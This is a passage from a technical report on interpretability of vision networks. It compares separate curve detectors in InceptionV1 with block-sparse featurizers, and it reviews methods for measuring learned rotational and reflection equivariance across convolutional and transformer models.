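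The ten detectors in our example have a constant and two harmonics, which together take 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 dimensions. Five of the detectors, 72 degrees apart, are therefore enough to compute the response at any angle α. The weight on the detector at θₖ is

(1 + 2 cos(α − θₖ) + 2 cos 2(α − θₖ)) / 5.

For the missing detector at 36 degrees, the weights on the detectors at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees are 0.65, 0.65, −0.25, 0.20 and −0.25. Applying these weights to the responses above gives 1.96, the correct value.

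For this family, the two views describe the same activations in different coordinates. We can convert the ten responses into harmonics and back without losing information. The circulant weights between two such families are simpler in harmonics, because they act on each harmonic separately. Which description is better depends on how well it fits a trained network, where a ReLU cuts off the tuning curves and the members aren't exact copies.

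### From single directions to blocks

An ordinary SAE is committed to the first view, because each of its features is one direction with a strength. In *Structuring Sparsity*, published in June 2026, Thomas Fel and colleagues replace the direction with a block of several directions. Their block-sparse featurizer (BSF) rewrites an activation vector as

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g,

where D_g holds the b directions of block g and z_g is a list of b coordinates, positive or negative. For each input, only the k blocks with the largest norm ‖z_g‖ stay on. The norm measures how strongly the feature is present, and the direction of z_g within the block shows which version of it is present.

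A block of two directions with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) is enough to represent a circle. Its norm is 1 at every angle, so the block stays active throughout the rotation. A ReLU on the coordinates would limit the block to the quarter of the circle where both are positive, so Fel and colleagues leave it out. The norm plays the same role as the sum of squares in the energy model of complex cells, but the featurizer also keeps the position on the circle, which a complex cell discards.

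An SAE can approximate the circle by placing many directions around it. If one direction is active at a time, ten evenly spaced directions leave about 3.2 percent of the circle's variance unexplained, and twenty leave about 0.8 percent. A block avoids this approximation, but only if its coordinates switch on and off together. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that if the coordinates could be selected independently, the block would become a set of ordinary single-direction features.

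Fel and colleagues derive this rule from an assumption about the activations. Each block is usually off, and when it is on, every position within a ball is equally likely. The most probable code then minimizes the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each active block. Under this assumption, a block fits a filled disc as well as it fits a loop, so any loop inside a block has to come from the data.

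The BSF was tested on artificial data with 128 known components in 128 dimensions. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes (manifolds), such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of four components. The score for each component was the share of its variance reconstructed by the block whose activity best predicted its presence. The three versions of the BSF reached an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, close to the 0.99 of a reference method that was given the list of active components. An SAE reached about 0.53, even though each component could use as many SAE directions as it had dimensions.

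The data follow the BSF's assumption, a sum of a few low-dimensional shapes, so its success shows that the method works when the assumption is true. The SAE's low score also doesn't mean that it lost half the information, because if it spreads a circle over ten directions, all ten together might reconstruct the circle even though no two of them can. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes three ways in which SAEs cover such shapes. In shattering, each feature covers one spot. In compact capture, a few features act as shared coordinates. In dilution, which lies between the two, features cover partly overlapping regions. Goodfire observed dilution in real networks, and its researchers could regroup such features by clustering those whose activity was statistically related.

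### One block for all the curves

For InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues report a single block that stays active for drawn curves at every angle. They gave the block 16 directions, far more than a circle needs. The first three harmonics of its output account for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance.

The higher harmonics could be an artifact, because a Fourier decomposition can describe noise too. To test this, the researchers kept only the first harmonic of the block's input in Appendix E and replaced the rest with random noise of the same total strength, drawn independently at each of 1,800 angles. When they passed this input through the same trained block, the second and third harmonics each had about 0.04 percent of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the real response. When the input was the first harmonic alone, without noise, the block produced no other harmonics.

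The control rules out noise as the source of the higher harmonics, so they come from the network. But a family of entirely separate detectors would also pass this control, since smooth tuning curves narrower than a cosine always have higher harmonics. It is more useful to compare the measured harmonics with those that such a family would produce.

We can calculate these from the earlier model of the curve detectors, with the tuning curve cos 2Δ cut off at 45 degrees. The model's only link to the data is the cut-off. Here are its shares of variance beside those that Fel and colleagues measured:

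| Harmonic | Separate detectors (model) | Raw response of InceptionV1 | Output of the curve block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 44% | 59% |
| 2 | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 16% | 17% | 12% |
| 4 | 6% | 7% | 7% |

The model is close to the raw response, closer than the block is. Some of the agreement may be chance, because neurons with other tuning curves may also contribute to the raw response. But detectors that each cover about a quarter of the circle are enough to explain roughly how the variance divides. Fel and colleagues describe the higher harmonics as a discovery about how the network represents curves. The harmonics are a new measurement, but they aren't evidence for a continuous feature over separate detectors.

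The calculation also shows that, in the model, treating the family as one continuous feature saves few dimensions. A constant and four harmonics account for almost all of the response, but they take nine dimensions, and the family has only ten neurons. Although a single angle gives the position on the loop, the loop spans nearly all the dimensions the neurons provide.

Training put the whole circle into one block, when it could have divided the angles among several. This is an empirical result that doesn't follow from the existence of a rotated family, though it is more likely with a block of 16 directions than with a block of two. Fel and colleagues don't report how much of the layer's response to curves this block reconstructs, or how much other blocks reconstruct. Both figures would help to show whether the block holds the whole family.

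### Do some curve families repeat after 180 degrees?

In 2020, researchers observed that certain families of curve-detecting neurons repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the neurons reading off the second harmonic.

The article they cite, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* by Olah and colleagues, does say that some rotated features repeat after 180 degrees, but the labels in its figure appear to apply this to edge and line detectors, not curve detectors. A blog post about the paper, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* by Fel, Kowal and Byun, credits the observation to a different article from the same year, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*. That article's passage on curve-based features mentions S-shapes, which do look the same after a half turn, but it doesn't say that curve detectors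 repeat at 180 degrees. The remark therefore seems to be a misreading when applied to curve detectors, though this doesn't affect the measured harmonics.

The proposed explanation isn't needed for lines either. A line looks the same after a half turn, so the tuning curve of a line detector has only even harmonics, whatever else the layer contains. A curve detector can respond at only one angle and still contribute to the second harmonic, as every detector in our ten-member example does.

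### Counting the bits

A block can store more per feature than a single direction can, so comparing reconstruction errors alone would favour large blocks. Fel and colleagues instead compare description lengths, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a chosen accuracy. This total includes the bits needed to identify the active blocks, send their coordinates, and correct what the reconstruction misses (the residual), plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

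Identifying which k of G blocks are active takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose them. For 10 of 1,000 blocks, this is about 78 bits. If each block has four directions, an SAE with the same directions needs about 319 bits to identify 40 active directions out of 4,000. The block code uses about 241 fewer bits because it identifies four directions at a time.

The other terms can cancel this saving. Both codes send 40 coordinates, but the SAE can use any 40 directions, so its residual should be smaller. The activations in the main experiment have 768 dimensions, and in the paper's basic formula, doubling the residual variance in a dimension adds half a bit if that variance is already above the accuracy threshold. If the block code had twice the SAE's residual variance in every dimension, it would need up to 384 more bits for the residual.

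An SAE also doesn't need to activate four directions for each feature. Suppose ten circles are present out of 1,000 possible circles. A code with blocks of two uses 78 bits to identify them and sends 20 coordinates. An SAE with ten directions around each circle uses 111 bits to identify 10 directions out of 10,000, and sends 10 strengths. The extra 33 bits specify which tenth of each circle is active. If each coordinate or strength takes more than about 3.3 bits, the SAE's code is shorter before we count the residual. The residual has to correct angular errors of up to 18 degrees, which matters more as the required accuracy rises.

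We have to measure which effect is larger. Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on the last layer of DINOv3, a recent vision model that learns without labels. They allowed an error of 20 percent of the variance because classification and segmentation barely suffered at that level, although depth estimation needed more accuracy. When the directions inside each block were perpendicular, every block size they plotted gave a shorter description than single directions did, and the best size was between two and four.

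In these plots, the number of blocks and the number of active blocks stay fixed while the block size changes. Naming the active blocks therefore takes the same amount of information as naming single directions, so the measured advantage of blocks must come from smaller residuals, which more than offset the extra coordinates and the larger dictionary. For a version with fewer constraints, the best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions sometimes did at least as well as larger blocks. The researchers call the minima shallow and trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

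They also measured how many dimensions the blocks use. The stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, averaged between two and four even in blocks with 16 directions. Stable rank doesn't count a feature's independent properties. The curve block's main property is a single angle and its first three harmonics span six dimensions, but its stable rank is about 3.4 if the first harmonic divides its variance evenly between two directions. These results cover all of DINOv3's features together, so they support blocks as a general tool but don't show that a rotated family in InceptionV1 has a shorter description as a block.

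### The case for separate detectors

Fel and colleagues call the multiplicity of SAE features for curves "an artifact of the featurizer". That may be right for SAE features, but InceptionV1 also divides the circle of orientations among its neurons, which were trained without a sparsity penalty. They also cite a 2018 result by Sengupta and colleagues that localized detectors spread along a continuous shape can be the best solution for a network that has to preserve similarities between its inputs. Separate detectors can therefore arise in the network itself, without an SAE.

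The ReLU is another reason to treat the individual neurons as meaningful. It acts on each neuron separately, so mixing them into other coordinates first changes the computation. Within a block, by contrast, any rotated set of axes works equally well. The loop can describe the activations that come out of the ReLU, but explaining how the network produces them requires the individual neurons. The hand-written circuit in *Curve Circuits* was also built from separate neurons.

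A list of detectors can also record exceptions. Olah and colleagues warn that one member of a family may be wired slightly differently from the rest, and that treating the family as equivariant would then leave gaps in our understanding. A block could represent an irregular loop, but describing it with a few harmonics would smooth out the irregularity.

Two curves at the same place are harder to represent with a single loop. If one is at 0 degrees and the other at 180, their first harmonics are opposite and cancel, so anyone who read the angle from the first harmonic would conclude that there was no curve. The second harmonics add up, so the full response still has two peaks. But the combined point is no longer on the loop, and a model in which each active feature contributes one point on its loop cannot represent it. With separate detectors, both would fire. How often this matters depends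 on how often photographs contain such pairs within one neuron's window.

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao et al., 2024) gives a stricter test of when several dimensions belong to one feature. The feature must not be separable into parts that are independent or that never occur together. If each curve detector covered only 18 degrees on either side, no two of the ten would respond to the same single curve, and the family would split into ten features. The real detectors overlap, and at any angle two or three of them respond in a fixed relation to one another, so the test favours one continuous feature. The result depends on the degree of overlap, though, and a family with narrower tuning could give the opposite answer.

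Neither the overlap nor the description length shows that later layers use the loop as a unit. Engels and colleagues changed activations along a circle in language models doing modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and the output changed predictably. Fel and colleagues did something similar in an image generator, where moving within one block changed the shape of a pretzel, but they report no such experiment for the curve block. One could shift the curve block's output by 18 degrees, to an angle between two detectors, and check whether mixed4a neurons respond as they would to a curve turned by that amount.

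*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), the main reply to the paper so far, agrees with its central result that blocks recover curved shapes as single units where SAEs break them into fragments. However, it finds that features still split across several blocks, even when the data contain no correlations that would encourage splitting. The parts tend to lie almost at right angles to each other. A modified rule for choosing the active blocks recovers much of the loss, but a dictionary with blocks of different sizes fails because features settle into blocks of the wrong size early in training.

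This kind of splitting could be misleading for a rotated family. The harmonics of an evenly spaced family lie in orthogonal planes, so a featurizer might put the first harmonic in one block and the second in another. The second block would then look like a separate feature that repeats every 180 degrees, although the network had only curve detectors. No one has reported this for InceptionV1, but the possibility makes the number of blocks no more reliable a count of features than the number of SAE directions.

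*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), later work by other researchers, also uses blocks. It claims only that block structure makes multidimensional features possible, and it adds guidance from objects in the image to make the groups more coherent. Goodfire, whose researchers developed the BSF, still considers single directions useful as long as we remember their limits.

We can also keep both descriptions. *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (2018) starts with separate sparse units and places them in a second space, where transformations of the input become approximately straight paths. For the curve family, the units would record which detectors fire, and the second space would record that the detector at 36 degrees lies between those at 0 and 72. At present this seems the best reading of the evidence on curves. The network computes with separate, overlapping detectors, and the loop is a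 good summary of how their responses are related.

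## How exact and how widespread is learned rotational symmetry?

The curve detectors are one family in one layer of one network, and they may be unusually regular. How much of a vision network a template and a group can describe depends on how closely the members of a family match, which layers contain such families, and which networks learn them. These questions need separate answers because a layer could hold one nearly perfect family among hundreds of unrelated neurons, and a network could classify rotated pictures well without containing any rotated families.

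### From rotations to reflections

In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues find rotated families mostly in early vision, while pairs of horizontally flipped neurons become common in the middle layers. These pairs include detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, for S-curves and their mirror images, and for a human on either side of an animal. Some hue families continue a little deeper than rotated families, with colour centre-surround neurons appearing up to the seventh or eighth layer.

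Families of features related by a left-right flip have at most two members, because flipping twice restores the original. An S-curve looks the same after a half turn, but no rotation turns it into its mirror image. A pattern that is its own mirror image, such as a face seen from the front, has no separate partner. Reflection can therefore halve the description of a layer at best, while ten rotations could shorten it tenfold. A flip moves every pixel exactly onto a pixel position, so the grid allows an exact match, which it prevents for a turn of 36 degrees.

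The weights of these pairs follow the patterns we saw for rotation. A neuron for a human on the left and an animal on the right might have these weights along a row:

| Input | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human detector | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dog detector | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A human on the left and a dog on the right give 1 + 1 = 2, and the opposite arrangement gives −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. The partner neuron has the same rows in reverse order. The numbers are invented, but the signs match the circuit Olah and colleagues describe. This circuit works like the one for high-low frequency detectors, with humans and dogs in place of fine and coarse texture. In another circuit, the network combines left-facing and right-facing dog heads into a detector that responds to either, and the weights again flip from one input to the other.

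Other variations are looser, and the neurons they relate don't behave like an orbit. Besides snout length and the pairs of human and dog neurons, Olah and colleagues mention neurons that differ in camera perspective, in a network trained on scenes. We can go from a short snout to a long one, but repeating the step takes us past the end of the set, and combining it with a change of species may lead to a neuron that doesn't exist. So we have no group from which to predict how many neurons a set should contain or which weights should match.

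### Why photographs might favour this order

The most natural explanation is that photographs have a preferred orientation at large scales and much less of one at small scales. A patch a few pixels wide might contain an edge at almost any angle, since even the outline of a ball has all of them. A larger patch is more likely to contain part of an animal or a car, with legs or wheels at the bottom. Few photographs show these objects upside down, because of gravity and because people hold cameras level. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) note in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that ImageNet has very few upside-down dogs or vehicles. But a dog can face left as easily as right, so a mirrored copy of a dog detector remains useful at scales where rotated copies no longer are.

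This explanation is a conjecture, although two experiments bear on parts of it. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) trained a small convolutional network on three versions of a handwritten digit dataset. The digits were upright in one version and randomly rotated by multiples of 90 degrees in the other two, where the network had to ignore the rotation in one and report it in the other. The early and middle layers showed about the same rotation equivariance in all three cases. The explanation predicts this for small patches, because upright digits already contain strokes at many angles. The later layers differed, as we would expect if they respond to whole digits.

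In the other experiment, which concerns larger patterns, Kvinge and colleagues trained four architectures to classify ships in overhead images, where no orientation is special. The final features of networks that started from ImageNet weights changed more under rotation than those of networks that started from random weights. The randomly initialized networks became slightly less invariant during training, so training on the ship images didn't cause their advantage. More likely, ImageNet had given the other networks features that depend on objects being upright. Neither experiment looks at families of neurons in the middle layers, where reflection replaces rotation as the main symmetry.

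### Early measurements of whole layers

Inspecting neurons one by one doesn't scale to many networks, so other researchers have tried to give a whole layer or network a score. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a map M that predicts the effect of a transformation g on the activations φ(x):

φ(gx) ≈ Mφ(x).

The same M has to work for every image. If a layer loses no information, some such map always exists, because we could recover the image, transform it and run the layer again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore required M to be simple. They began with HOG, a hand-designed method that counts the edges in each direction within small cells. A left-right flip only reorders these counts. A quarter turn only approximately reorders them, because HOG usually has nine orientation bins, 20 degrees apart, and the turn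 moves an edge by four and a half bins.

They fitted M to 1,000 photographs. Without constraints, M had about a million entries even for a small patch and overfitted badly. It did much better when each predicted value could depend on only a few of the original ones, as we would expect if rotation mostly reorders features. For convolutional networks, they first rearranged the positions, then used small learned filters to swap and mix the channels. They found that most layers change in a simple, linear way when the image is flipped or turned. This method gives full credit to a family of rotated features, because M can move activity from one member to another, but it would also give full credit to a layer that copied the pixels. The matrix that Erdogan and Lucic fit to their networks has the same limitation.

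Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead measured the effect of very small transformations. For rotation, we turn the image by a small angle t, run the network, turn the output back by t, and ask how fast the result changes:

Lf(x) = d/dt [R(−t) f(R(t)x)] at t = 0.

Here R(t) rotates an image or a feature map by t. If f is equivariant, Lf(x) is zero, because rotating the output back cancels the effect of rotating the input. The local equivariance error is the squared length of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images. A classifier's scores have no spatial positions to rotate back, so for them the error measures how quickly a small rotation of the image changes the scores.

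Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 classifiers. More accurate networks were less sensitive to small shifts and to rotation. Vision transformers and convolutional networks of equal accuracy were similarly sensitive, so convolution gave no clear advantage. Larger models, more data and better training recipes often reduced sensitivity to shifts more than an architectural change designed to reduce it.

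Much of the remaining error comes from aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the grid appears as a coarser one. Suppose a feature map contains stripes of 0.3 cycles per pixel. The sharp corners that a ReLU creates add a component of 0.6 cycles per pixel, but the grid can't represent frequencies above 0.5, so the component appears as stripes of 0.4 cycles per pixel. If the image moves half a pixel to the right, these false stripes move three quarters of a pixel to the left. Small rotations cause similar errors, so even a family with perfectly matched weights would not be exactly equivariant.

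These results describe the class scores and are not direct evidence about rotated families. They also concern small transformations. A network's scores might barely change when a photograph is turned by one degree, yet the network might still fail when the photograph is turned on its side. *Quick ViTs* (2025), a study of transformers with built-in symmetry, tested models on randomly rotated photographs after training without such rotations. Only a fully invariant model kept its accuracy, while the accuracy of the others fell significantly.

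Transformers can learn to handle large rotations when the training data include them. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer, pretrained on unlabelled images, on handwritten digits rotated by any angle. Its error was 1.14 percent, half that of Cohen and Welling's network with built-in quarter turns. The best specialized network in the comparison reached 0.68 percent.

### Looking for a matching channel

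The measure that Bruintjes and colleagues designed comes closer to the families in InceptionV1. For each channel, they turn the image and look for any channel in the same layer whose original map, once turned, matches the new one:

equivariance of channel c = max over c′ of S(f(gx)_c, g·f(x)_c′),

where S is the correlation between two maps. An invariance score compares the channel only with itself. The four edge detectors at the start of this report would get a perfect equivariance score for quarter turns but a lower invariance score, because each detector's match is a different channel. The researchers confirmed that the measure gives perfect scores on two small networks that they had built by hand, one invariant and one equivariant.

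They then measured four convolutional networks, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which also divides the image into patches but processes them with fully connected layers. Rotation equivariance was higher than rotation invariance in the early parts of all six networks. This suggests that many networks represent different angles in different channels, as InceptionV1 does. The two scores were identical for shifts, so the networks don't use separate channels for different positions.

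The convolutional networks had more rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers than the other two, but the vision transformer had the most after the final averaging over positions. This probably explains why Gruver and colleagues, who compared outputs, found no advantage for convolution.

Random crops and a mixture of other image changes increased shift equivariance during training, and so did using narrower networks. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that a network with fewer channels has to represent images more efficiently. These experiments didn't measure rotation, so they don't show that a small network learns more rotated curve detectors than a large one.

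The six networks also give some evidence that shift equivariance in early and middle layers correlates with higher accuracy on ImageNet. Rotation equivariance had little correlation with accuracy before the final averaging. This makes sense if rotated families help with edges and textures while objects stay upright, but six networks are too few to conclude much from.

The measure can overstate how well channels form families because it takes the best match among all the channels, and a layer with many channels is more likely to contain a good match by chance. It also doesn't require the matches to form a cycle, so several channels could share the same partner. Scores for untrained networks of the same size would show how much of the result comes from chance matches.

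### Why a nearly perfect family can get a low score

If the ten curve detectors in mixed3b matched perfectly and the other 470 neurons averaged 0.4, the average score for the whole layer would be 0.41. A layer's score mostly reflects its typical neurons, so a small family hardly affects it, however exact the family's symmetry is.

The choice of angle can also lower the score of a family that has no defects. The measure of Bruintjes and colleagues works only for multiples of 90 degrees, because other turns don't map the grid onto itself. Ten evenly spaced detectors are 36 degrees apart, so a quarter turn moves a curve by two and a half detectors, and the nearest matches are 18 degrees off. With the model tuning curve from earlier (cos 2Δ, cut off at 45 degrees), and with all curve angles equally common, the correlation between detectors 18 degrees apart is 0.79. A half turn moves a curve by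 exactly five detectors and gives a correlation of 1. The average over turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees is therefore 0.86.

The most serious problem arises when a measure turns the feature maps but leaves the channels in place. Take the edge detectors for "right" and "up" before their ReLU. On a patch that brightens in the direction θ, they give

(6 cos θ, 6 sin θ).

As the patch turns, these responses change at rates of −6 sin θ and 6 cos θ, whose squares add up to 36 at every angle. Turning the maps back only moves positions, so it doesn't cancel this change at the centre of rotation. The Lie derivative therefore gives a large error for a pair of filters that we can steer exactly to any angle. If we also turned the pair of responses back, the error would be zero.

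Kvinge and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks on rotated digits. The networks classified over 98 percent of the test digits correctly, yet after a small change at the start of training, no layer became much more equivariant. They conclude that the final layers produce the invariance. That may be true, but their main measure compared each channel only with itself, so it couldn't have detected a rotated family if one had formed. They limit their claim to the simple kind of equivariance that this measure tests.

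In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't require specifying how a transformation should change the channels. CKA compares the similarity of a layer's activations for each pair of images before and after the transformation. If two images produce the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), their dot product is 0. If a quarter turn of both images changes these to (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), the dot product is still 0. After subtracting averages, CKA collects these products for all pairs into one table for the original images and another for the transformed images. It then measures how well the two tables agree, and is 1 whenever the transformation only reorders or rotates the activations.

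They compared CKA with the local equivariance error on networks that process sets of points. Lower values should mean more equivariance in both columns:

| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in rotation symmetry | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trained on rotated data | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Trained without rotations | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The one exactly symmetric network has the highest local error, and the untrained network has the lowest. The untrained network's features hardly change with any input, so they hardly change under rotation either.

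CKA has the opposite weakness, because a high score doesn't show that a layer contains rotated families. Schlesinger and colleagues also applied it to raw pixels, with no network, and found a perfect score for quarter turns, which only reorder pixels. A score below 1 can still rule out exact equivariance of this kind. The pixel test is also useful as a control, because it isolates the error from interpolation, which was about 0.0001 at the other angles they tested. Any measurement of how exactly a family matches should subtract this kind of error first.

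A test image that looks the same after a half turn makes any network seem invariant to half turns, so Bruintjes and colleagues left out the digits 0, 1, 6 and 8. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) likewise uses a Japanese character with few symmetries as the single image it rotates through 360 angles.

### Transformers and self-supervised models

In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) compare recent kinds of architecture layer by layer. They make small random changes to an image, rotating it by up to 15 degrees and slightly shifting and resizing it. Their equivariance score measures how well a linear map can recover the original spatial pattern of activity from the new one. Their invariance score is high only if the pattern also stays where it was.

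| Network | Equivariance, first layers | Equivariance, last layers | Invariance, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.47 | at most about 0.06 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.36 | about 0.60 | about 0.09 |

The convolutional network is highly equivariant in its early layers, and its equivariance gradually declines with depth. Inception-V4, a later relative of InceptionV1, follows a similar trend. The vision transformer's equivariance starts much lower, peaks at about 0.59 in the middle layers and then declines. In a smaller convolutional network, training on images with the same random changes raised the equivariance of the deepest layers from about 0.45 to 0.62 and also raised their invariance.

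The score in the first column combines rotation with shifts and changes of size, and convolution handles shifts by design, so the column is weak evidence that convolutional networks have far more rotated families in early layers. The method also pairs each channel with itself. Schlesinger and colleagues show that it recognizes a feature map that has turned in place, but treats the information as lost when activity has moved between channels. A rotated family should therefore lower the score, because even a turn of 15 degrees passes some activity to the neighbouring detector.

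Using CKA, Schlesinger and colleagues found that training on transformed data made the last layer more equivariant on most tasks, in both transformers and convolutional networks. Colorizing photographs was an exception, perhaps because it depends more on texture than on position. The result concerns the last layer, so it doesn't show whether the early layers of transformers contain families like those in InceptionV1.

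There is less evidence on the symmetries of self-supervised models, which learn without labels. Kvinge and colleagues compared how much the final features of four convolutional networks change when an image is mirrored. The features changed least in a network trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method that rewards similar outputs for altered versions of one image, including mirror images, and different outputs for different images. DINO trains one network to match another's outputs on altered versions of the same image, without contrasting different images. The features of the network trained with DINO did not consistently change less than those of the two networks trained with labels, so learning without labels doesn't seem to produce the invariance by itself.

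Some evidence suggests that the symmetry for hue extends beyond InceptionV1. Sun shifted the hue of coloured shapes and tracked the activations in trained vision networks. The first two harmonics accounted for 84 to 88 percent of the variation and lay in nearly the same planes for every shape. In four networks, operations based on this structure worked less well in deeper layers. This decline is consistent with the disappearance of hue families in InceptionV1, but networks can have orderly hue responses without such families, and Sun found even more order in an untrained network.

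### A network with sixteen rotations built in

All these measurements look for symmetry in networks that are already trained. In 2020, Olah and colleagues also built symmetry into a network before training it on ImageNet. The network was roughly inspired by InceptionV1. Half of its neurons came in families of 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. The team made no effort to tune the network, and they describe its test accuracy as "abysmal".

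The network's version of mixed3b contained counterparts of four large families from InceptionV1: curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors of divots (sharp curves that stick out) and detectors of fur parting in a particular direction. The architecture guaranteed that any oriented feature would have 16 copies, but it didn't determine what the feature would be, so training could have produced quite different families.

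Olah and colleagues count this as a successful prediction, and it is a meaningful one. If the researchers had only read the curve family into a collection of unrelated neurons, curves would have little reason to reappear as a template in a network with different constraints. The result also suggests that a network can arrive at these features without learning each angle separately. The network's poor accuracy makes the result less useful as a guide to good classifiers, but the result does show that the four families can form in a network that classifies poorly.

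The experiment can't show how exact the natural families are, because its copies are exact by construction, apart from errors due to the pixel grid. It also doesn't show that a network would learn rotated copies without being forced to. An invariant neuron can't respond to a curve at only one angle, so any oriented curve detector had to be in the half with rotated copies.

The researchers matched the families informally, by looking at visualizations, and they don't report how many families lacked a counterpart in either network. They also knew which features they hoped to find. In a stricter comparison, researchers would fix the list of expected families in advance, have people who don't know which network an image came from do the matching, and compare tuning curves as well as visualizations. They would also train several networks, since a single one can't show how reliably training produces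 the same templates.
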